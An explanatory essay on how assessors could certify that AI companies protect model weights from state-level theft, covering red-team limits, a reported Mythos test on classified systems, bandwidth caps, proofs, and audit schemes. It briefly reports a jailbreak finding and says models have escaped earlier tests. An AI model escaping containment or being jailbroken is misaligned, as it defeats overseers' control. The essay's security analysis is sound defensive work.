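A red team's capability affects what its result shows only if the team fails. If six testers copy the weights in three months, their success disproves the claim that 1,000 specialists would fail, however skilled the six are. It also doesn't matter whether they found the route by luck, because they can repeat the attack in front of the assessor, and anyone who knew the steps could do the same until the company closed the route.

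What a successful attack shows depends on what the testers were given. If they began with the credentials of three senior administrators, their success refutes a claim that the system can resist attackers who could get those credentials, but perhaps not a claim that it can resist criminals who couldn't. A retest after the repairs can show that the old route is closed, but the company's earlier confidence was misplaced, and an assessor should ask what else the company overlooked.

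A red-team success can refute a claim only if others can find out what succeeded. They cannot do so for one striking result from 2026. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that an AI tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. The tool was Anthropic's Mythos model. Warner attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

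The Economist printed the remark, and it spread widely online. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, the magazine's defence editor, Shashank Joshi, then said he had quoted Warner accurately but that people sharing the line had dropped its context. The model had taken part in an authorised exercise, not an outside attack on the government. The setting of the remark also changed in the retelling. Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours* places it at a hearing of the Intelligence Committee, of which Warner is vice-chair, whereas the Associated Press names the Banking Committee.

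The best evidence comes from an official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press for *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems as part of Project Glasswing, and that the model had found some vulnerabilities within hours. But this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. So a second source supports the claims that the test took place and that the model found vulnerabilities quickly, but nobody has publicly confirmed that it broke into any of the systems, let alone "almost all" of them.

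Both accounts may be honest if Rudd said something more careful that Warner compressed, or the official could have been playing down an embarrassing result. The Next Web (2026) argued that the model's capability was not in dispute, whether or not the more colourful account was true. That is reasonable, since Mythos had already found thousands of zero-days elsewhere, but a capable attacker doesn't always get in. According to the Associated Press, more than 100 security experts told the government in a letter that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The experts wanted restrictions on the models lifted, so they had a reason to make the models sound ordinary. If they were right, other attackers could have found the same weaknesses.

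On 12 June, the day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its newer models. According to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026), the order cited an undisclosed concern, later described as a narrow finding about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The restrictions are therefore not evidence of a break-in, though their timing might suggest a connection.

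The story matters for certification because US agencies formally authorise their classified systems before using them, with an official reviewing the evidence and accepting the remaining risk. RAND's SL5 benchmark includes protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. If Rudd's account is accurate as Warner told it, a system could meet that part of the benchmark and still be compromised by a new kind of attacker within a day.

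The public record doesn't support such a strong conclusion. "Classified" covers several levels of secrecy, and a "system" could be a whole network or a single program. The model's starting access is also unknown. The government keeps many classified networks off the internet, so the testers may have given the model a foothold or a copy of the software. Success with that access would still be serious, but different from breaking in from outside. On the official's account, the test shows only that authorised systems contained flaws that a new tool could find quickly. The officials who authorised those systems may have known about some of the flaws and accepted the risk. An assessor would learn far more from a short table showing how many systems the model attacked, what access it had at the start and what it reached.

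### Who attacks, who pays and for how long

Even under a generous specification, testers face limits that thieves don't. The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may prepare for months and ignore law and ethics, while testers can do neither. Leg-ups make up for some of this, but testers still can't find out whether blackmail would work.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo argues that the government should do the testing. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises against strategically important AI systems, using real zero-days, physical intrusion, deception and insider credentials. Nevo helped to write both RAND's 2024 report and the July 2026 proposal, so their support for tougher red-teaming is not independent. The argument is still strong, because a state's own hackers have tools and experience that no company can buy. Their power against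 OC5 routes might be several times that of a commercial team.

It would still be unclear how much of that power they would use. Each use of a zero-day risks exposing it, so an agency may prefer to keep its own for foreign targets. It may also be reluctant to tell the company about a flaw that it exploits elsewhere. An agency could avoid both problems by simulating its zero-days, but a commercial team can do that too, though with a less accurate idea of which footholds are realistic. American hackers would also use American methods, while a Chinese or Russian operation might rely on suppliers and recruits that they wouldn't think of.

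Another weakness of commercial tests is that the client pays the testers. Under TIBER-EU, the bank chooses its testers and is solely responsible for the choice, although the authority can block a firm that doesn't meet the requirements. DORA lets some firms use their own staff, as long as they hire outsiders for every third test. A client that wants few findings can leave an awkward system out of scope, choose a cheap team or be slow to provide leg-ups, all without asking the testers to go easy. The supervising authority makes this harder by being involved at each stage, but AI companies have no equivalent authority.

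Gekker and colleagues suggest approving testers in advance and rewarding them for thorough discovery. Testers may then exaggerate small findings to earn the reward, but a company can check a claimed break-in by asking them to repeat it. It has no similar way to check for attacks that a lazy team didn't try. Paying testers for success is therefore safer for a certificate than paying them a flat fee.

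Red-team results also become less informative over time. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that attackers have a usable route. A red team with a 60 percent chance of finding such a route, if one exists, finds nothing, which lowers the assessor's estimate to 9 percent. Suppose also that each quarter there is a 10 percent chance that some change, such as a new data centre or supplier, opens a new route. If the company waits three years for the next test, as a bank may, the chance of a route will have risen to 74 percent.

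If the same team tests every quarter and keeps finding nothing, the chance that a route exists settles at about 7 percent after each test and 17 percent just before the next. But if the team has only 10 percent power, the chance reaches 59 percent after three years and continues to rise. In this model, regular testing holds the risk down only if the team's power is greater than the chance that a new route appears between tests. The model is also optimistic, because it assumes that the team doesn't carry the same blind spots from one test to the next.

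AI attackers could make frequent testing affordable. A company could run the same model, with the same instructions and starting access, against its systems every week, and an assessor could run it against several companies and compare them. The assessor could also measure how reliably the model finds attack routes by planting different ones in hundreds of isolated copies of a system and counting how many it finds. No human team can repeat tests this consistently. The tests would need strict containment, since models have already escaped from earlier tests.

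A thousand runs of one model would not be independent tests, because the model may miss the same routes every time. A company could also learn to defend against that particular model without becoming more secure against other attackers. And a model that attacks computers can't spend three years befriending an engineer or plant a device in a warehouse. If an AI attacker failed to break in, that would therefore support a claim about resistance to that attacker and others like it, but hardly one about resistance to OC5.

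A red-team test that uses an AI model as the attacker would be more useful as a minimum requirement that gets stricter over time. The assessor can repeat the test whenever a more capable model comes out, so a company that passed in January may fail in June without having changed anything. If a model that anyone can rent reaches the company's model weights from an ordinary employee's account, the assessor can refuse that same day to certify the company at SL3 or higher.

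## Narrower claims that can be checked

When a red team starts with one engineer's login and fails to reach the weights, the assessor can report exactly that. A claim about a state attacker can take the same conditional form: *given this access, the attacker cannot do that*. This kind of claim is much weaker than a certificate of resistance, but engineers can test it, sometimes measure it and occasionally prove it.

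The condition also divides the work sensibly. Let A be the access that the claim allows the attacker. Then

P(theft) ≤ P(the attacker gets more than A) + P(theft, if the attacker gets no more than A).

An assessor who has studied the system might put the last term at 2 percent. An intelligence agency can better judge whether a top-priority operation would get more than A, because that depends on spies, bribes and unknown flaws. If the agency puts that chance at 30 percent, the overall chance of theft is at most 32 percent, though the assessor has vouched only for the 2 percent estimate.

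### An argument with its assumptions attached

An assurance case joins several such claims into one written argument, with the evidence and assumptions behind each. Engineers of safety-critical systems have long written them. Suppose a company keeps a 2-terabyte model in one building, and an assessor wants to support this claim: *until the end of 2027, an attacker with one employee's login and control of one server beside the weights cannot get more than 90 gigabytes out of the building before staff cut the connection.* The argument might look like this:

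| Step | Evidence | Assumption | What would void it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outgoing connections together carry at most 1 megabyte a second | Inspection of the cables, attempts to send data faster | The maker of the limiting device left no way around the limit | A new connection or a change to the device |
| Staff notice the copying and cut the connection within 24 hours | 29 unannounced mock thefts, all stopped in time | A real thief is no harder to notice | New monitoring software or a new team |
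| Nobody carries the data out | Searches at the door, two people present whenever anyone handles a disk | The guards and the two people aren't accomplices | A new security contractor |
| 90 gigabytes is too little to be useful | Attempts by outside researchers to compress the model | No thief has a much better method | A published advance in compression |

The 90-gigabyte figure comes from the first two steps, since 1 megabyte a second for 24 hours is 86.4 gigabytes, about 4 percent of the model. A reader who doubts the conclusion can point to the row they think is wrong. When someone discovers a new kind of attack, the assessor can check which rows it affects instead of starting again.

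The last column matters because a company changes its systems constantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every certificate list the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of them changes. Aviation regulators do something similar when an approved organisation changes its activities. As Brundage and colleagues concede, AI companies change their systems far more often, and nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. A fixed expiry date helps by limiting how long a certificate stays valid after a change that nobody reports.

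An assurance case can still leave something out. If the company has a forgotten backup in another building, every row in the table may be true and the weights may still be easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an "abstraction error". One of their examples is a company that guards its public service well but leaves its stored weights comparatively exposed. They want auditors to build a case for the whole organisation, but say the method still needs research. Until then, it would be sensible to pay a second group to look for missing rows.

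### A limit on what can leave

The first row of the table is unusual in that it hardly depends on the attacker's skill. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, make such a limit central to their draft standard. They keep the weights in "Weight Enclaves", groups of machines that are separate even from the rest of the company's isolated network, and use hardware to restrict how fast data can leave. At 1 megabyte a second, 2 terabytes would take

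2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds,

or about 23 days. The same limit applies to legitimate output. With about four bytes of text to a token, the trade-off looks like this:

| Limit | Time to send 2 terabytes | Text the connection can carry |
|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 2.5 million tokens a second |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 250,000 tokens a second |
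| 100 kilobytes a second | 7.6 months | 25,000 tokens a second |
| 32 kilobytes a second | 2 years | 8,000 tokens a second |

Thiergart and colleagues write that such caps prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected", but this is true only of very low caps. The intruders who used the BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed for nearly 400 days, long enough to send seventeen copies of the model at 1 megabyte a second. A cap that high protects the weights only if someone notices the theft within about three weeks. To prevent theft for two years without detection, the company would need the limit in the last row.

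Several other things must also be true for the cap to matter:

- The limit has to apply to all the exits together. Ten connections with 1 megabyte a second each would let the model out in 2.3 days.
- It has to cover every copy. A thief with access to two enclaves that hold the same model could take half from each and finish in 12 days.
- The weights must not shrink much. Rounding each 16-bit number to 4 bits would cut the file to half a terabyte, which takes less than six days to send, at some cost in quality.
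- The limiting device has to keep working when the attacker controls every computer behind it.
- Nobody can carry the data past it. The draft has companies move larger files between enclaves on encrypted disks, so the security of those files depends on whoever guards the disks and the keys.

The draft also assumes that the model is much larger than the output the company needs to send, and calls for other controls where it isn't. At 50 tokens a second for each conversation, a limit of 1 megabyte a second would allow about 5,000 conversations at once. That could be enough for a company using the model for its own research, the main use Thiergart and colleagues have in mind, but not for a public service with millions of users. They suggest saving capacity by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. They have not yet settled on specific limits, and acknowledge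 that the cap might rule out training one model across several sites.

A cap also doesn't stop an attacker from collecting enough of the model's answers to train another model to imitate it, a technique known as distillation. Even so, few other claims about top-tier attackers are as easy to check, because an assessor can measure the rate of a connection in an afternoon and the arithmetic is the same for a criminal and a state.

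### What a proof proves

For the limiting device, a proof would be stronger evidence than any number of passed tests. One example is the 200,000-line proof of seL4, a small operating-system core, or kernel, which decides which program may use which memory. The seL4 project states that the machine code for two families of processor does what its specification describes "and nothing more". The kernel also enforces integrity, so that nobody can change data without permission, and confidentiality, so that nobody can read it without permission. According to the project, the proof rules out classes of common errors, including the buffer overflows that attackers often exploit, though not every version of the kernel has every property. An attacker who takes over one program on such a machine should therefore be unable to use a bug in the kernel to reach another program's memory.

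In 2018, about five years after researchers proved the confidentiality result, Spectre gave attackers another way to learn what was in that memory. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but any data it fetched stays in the cache, a small store of recently used memory that it can read quickly. An attacker can make the processor read a secret while it is running wrongly predicted instructions, and use that secret to choose which memory location to fetch. The attacker then times how long it takes to read each possible location. The fetched location reads fastest because it is in the cache, and its position reveals the secret.

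Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, describes Spectre as violating the property that seL4's developers had proved. Specialists in seL4 describe it differently. According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the proofs covered leaks through stored data that the kernel knows about and explicitly excluded leaks through timing. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that the verification had "no concept of time". On this account, the theorem is still true, and Spectre broke the broader conclusion that secrets on the machine would stay secret. The specialists' description is more exact, but Böhme is right about what a user would have cared about. An assessor would have needed to copy the theorem's scope into a certificate, because "confidentiality proved" alone would have misled the reader.

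The seL4 project lists what its proofs assume: some hand-written code, the code that starts the machine, the interface to the hardware, the hardware itself, and the behaviour of devices that can write directly to memory. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* argues that such a list is a strength, because an assessor can examine a few specific assumptions instead of thousands of lines of code. This is a good argument, but attackers can use the list too. Böhme describes researchers who studied two designs for small devices, both with security proofs, identified nine assumptions behind them, and found a way to exploit every one.

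Better software alone can't close the gap that Spectre exposed. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* proposes proving that timing leaks are absent on hardware that meets certain conditions, such as letting the kernel clear whatever one program leaves behind before another runs. But Sison (2026) reports that an earlier evaluation of common Intel-type and Arm processors found no instruction for clearing many of their internal stores, so some leaks could not be closed. A certificate against timing attacks would therefore have to specify the chip as well as the program.

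Proofs are also getting easier to produce. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how researchers used AI agents to help prove the correctness of xv6, a small operating system for teaching, in 102 days. A computer program checked the proof, so nobody had to read its 1.6 million lines. People still had to plan the work and decide what the final theorem should state, and the program can't check whether they chose the right theorem. The kernel has 6,657 lines, so the proof needed about 240 lines for each line of code. At that ratio, a system of 50 million lines would need 12 billion lines of proof. For the next few years, proofs are probably more realistic for small, critical parts, such as a kernel or the device that enforces an output cap, than for everything an AI company runs.

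### A chip that never gives up the weights

A model has to be decrypted before it can run, which exposes it to whoever controls the machine. Some chips have protected areas for this, but according to Thiergart and colleagues, manufacturers don't intend them to withstand physical attacks. Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger device, the secure weight module, which would hold the weights and do all the computing inside one sealed, tamper-resistant unit. A user could send a question and get an answer, but the module would have no command for reading the weights.

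The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions. The weights would sit in memory that can be written only once, with fixed wiring to the circuits that use them, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. An assessor would have much less to examine than in an ordinary server, and engineers might even be able to prove the most important properties. The claim would be attractively specific: *an attacker who controls every computer around the module, and can touch it, cannot extract the weights.*

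Nobody can yet certify that claim. Gekker and colleagues point out that FIPS 140-3, the usual American standard for devices that protect secret keys, was not designed with state attackers explicitly in scope. A laboratory checks a device against the standard's requirements, but this doesn't show what a state's specialists could do with stolen units, expensive equipment and several years. The proposed module would need stricter requirements, including hardened casings, automatic erasure when someone breaks in, and protection against attackers who measure its power use or radio emissions. Firms in the field estimated that resistance to state attackers would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away.

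The design also poses a harder problem than key storage, because no theory establishes which answers an AI model can safely give, whereas cryptographers spent decades working out which operations a key-storage device can safely perform. Gekker and colleagues suggest returning less detail with each answer or adding noise, and they treat distillation as an open problem. Their module is mainly for running a finished model, so the company would still need to protect the weights during training. It would also have to trust the factory that made the chip.

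### When one cause defeats every barrier

A company that combined an output cap, a verified kernel and a secure module would have the same problem as one with eight layers of security, because the barriers may not be independent. If they were, three that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail only 0.1 percent of the time. But a single event might also defeat all three. With *c* for the chance of that shared cause, *p* for the chance that each barrier fails on its own and *n* for the number of barriers, the overall chance of failure is

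*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*ⁿ.

| Barriers, each failing 10 percent of the time | No shared cause | Shared cause 5 percent of the time | Shared cause 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

With three barriers, an assessor who overlooked a 5 percent shared cause would report a risk about fifty times too low. The company would also spend its money badly, because a fourth barrier would barely change the actual risk of 5.1 percent, while removing most of the shared cause would cut that risk to 1.1 percent.

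The SL5 draft takes a sensible precaution of this kind by requiring the company to install two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, wherever two sites exchange data. A backdoor in one product then doesn't expose the traffic. But both devices may use the same encryption algorithm, so a mathematical breakthrough like those of 2026 could defeat both. They may also contain chips from the same factory, or the same administrator may manage them. Thiergart and colleagues repeat a warning from the American catalogue of controls that their draft extends, which is that more variety adds complexity and leads to more mistakes.

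A newer version of the problem arises when one AI agent writes a change to a security system and another approves it. The two agents may not provide independent checks. Gekker and colleagues warn that agents with similar training are likely to have the same blind spots and fall for the same malicious input. They recommend relying on human reviewers, hardware limits or proofs instead.

An assessor can look for shared suppliers, staff, algorithms and buildings, and each one the company removes lowers *c*. But the rest of *c* comes from causes nobody has thought of, so the assessor has to guess its size. An honest convention would be never to claim a risk below some floor, such as 1 percent, however many barriers a company adds.

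### Two schemes and their promises

The SL5 draft comes from a task force that began work in March 2025 and wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its members come from AI companies, government and the security industry. The first version appeared in March 2026 and mostly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff screening, so meeting it would not amount to full SL5.

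People describe the goal in different ways. The draft defines SL5 as a posture that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations, which is a little firmer than RAND's "could plausibly be claimed". The project's own web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, promises security "capable of withstanding" the most capable states. Nevo sets the goal of protecting AI systems from "the overwhelming majority of threat actors", which a system could achieve while losing to every top-tier attacker, since those are a tiny minority. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) was confident at least that the industry could make attacks "a lot more expensive". This last claim is the least reassuring, but it is the only one that would be fairly easy to support with evidence.

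An assessor could check most of the draft's individual requirements. Entrances need two interlocking doors. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the building stores its secrets. The company must rescreen the staff closest to the weights every 13 months, and nobody may be alone in the most protected areas. Thiergart and colleagues leave several questions open, including whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government's help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site manager would certify the buildings, and they also leave open whether this would provide meaningful assurance.

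The AI Assurance Levels proposed by Brundage and colleagues grade how far readers can trust an audit's conclusions, not how secure the company is.

| Level | Length and rough cost | What the auditor relies on | What the audit can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Ordinary access to the model, and mostly what the company reports | Any deliberate concealment |
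| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Internal records, interviews and some repeated tests | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring | Compromised hardware or monitoring |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Several independent teams and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways to evade checks, unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

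An AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company has reached only SL2. An AAL-4 audit could confirm that a company has installed every SL5 measure and that each one works, without establishing that a state would fail to get in. At the highest audit level, Brundage and colleagues have in mind a company that tries to deceive its auditor, and their methods suit that opponent well. Those methods can still miss new techniques and unknown flaws, which RAND expects a top-tier attacker to have.

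Even so, an assurance level beside the grade "at or just below SL3" would have helped in the dispute of December 2026, because readers would have known how much access the reviewers had. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier model developers and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if investment began quickly. Some co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI products and could gain business from the proposal, though the paper also calls for strict rules on auditors' conflicts of interest.

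### What a law can require

If a law required companies to keep their weights safe from every state, officials would have no way to tell whether a company had complied. They can more easily enforce a requirement that companies state their security goals. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can sign a code of practice to show compliance, and those that do must name the attackers their security is meant to stop. The list must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. It is arguable whether a company that expects state attacks could leave states off its list.

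California's SB 53 is looser. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no security level and names no class of attacker, but the state can fine a developer that doesn't follow its own framework. A company that promises less is therefore at less risk of a fine. Both approaches have the advantage of producing scope statements like Anthropic's, which outsiders can quote back to the company.

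Reporting duties differ more sharply. The EU code asks for a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including a theft of weights. SB 53 treats unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a company that discovered a theft by a foreign state might not have to report it under that provision if nobody had been hurt. Neither rule covers thefts that nobody notices, so a law could also require mock thefts and have companies report how many their staff missed.

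Inspectors could check what happens between tests. Gekker and colleagues mention the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every operating nuclear power plant. Someone who spent every day at an AI company might see engineers prop open a secure door or approve each other's requests without reading them, which an auditor who announced a visit a month ahead probably wouldn't see. Inspectors could grow too friendly with the staff, which is a reason to rotate them. Each would also be another insider whom a state could try to recruit, so they should be able to watch how people handle the weights but not to copy them.

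The law can let inspectors assume the worst about anything a company refuses to show them. Brundage and colleagues recommend this rule for auditors, and financial auditors already do much the same when a client withholds evidence. The rule suits security well because a company that wants a good result has to produce the evidence for it.

Liability does not require a certificate. A company that had to pay for harm others caused with its stolen model would have a reason to protect the weights even where no rule specified how. But a victim would have to prove that the attacker used that model and had stolen it from that company, which would be very hard if the theft left no trace. The damage could also exceed what the company is worth. Lawmakers might be tempted to shield certified companies from such claims, which would give companies a strong reason to look for the most lenient assessor.

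### Better behaviour or false confidence

Supporters of imperfect certificates can argue that preparing for one makes a company more secure, because it has to list its copies of the weights, repair what the testers find and put a named person in charge. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to fix many problems before an audit is even published. They also cite evidence from finance that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally. The British banks whose testers found passwords in spreadsheets benefited from knowing about them, although nobody certified that the banks were secure.

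Critics reply that companies learn to pass the assessment instead of improving their security. Gekker and colleagues warn that compliance could become "a box-checking exercise", and point to failures in finance, nuclear power and aviation as evidence that written standards are not enough. They also call for research into whether poor assessments create a false sense of security, which nobody has yet studied for AI companies. Readers can also misunderstand a careful certificate. Within days, people were repeating the newspaper's phrase "at or just below SL3" less precisely, and they might easily turn "could plausibly thwart" into "state-proof".

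The harm an overconfident assessor can do depends on what the certificate allows a company to do. Suppose the work of earning a certificate reduces the chance that a model is stolen over two years from 30 percent to 15. If the company would have built the model anyway, that work has halved the risk, even if the assessor was far too confident about the result. But if a regulator would have blocked the model without the certificate, the risk has risen from zero to 15 percent, and the assessor's overconfidence does real harm by leading the regulator to accept it.
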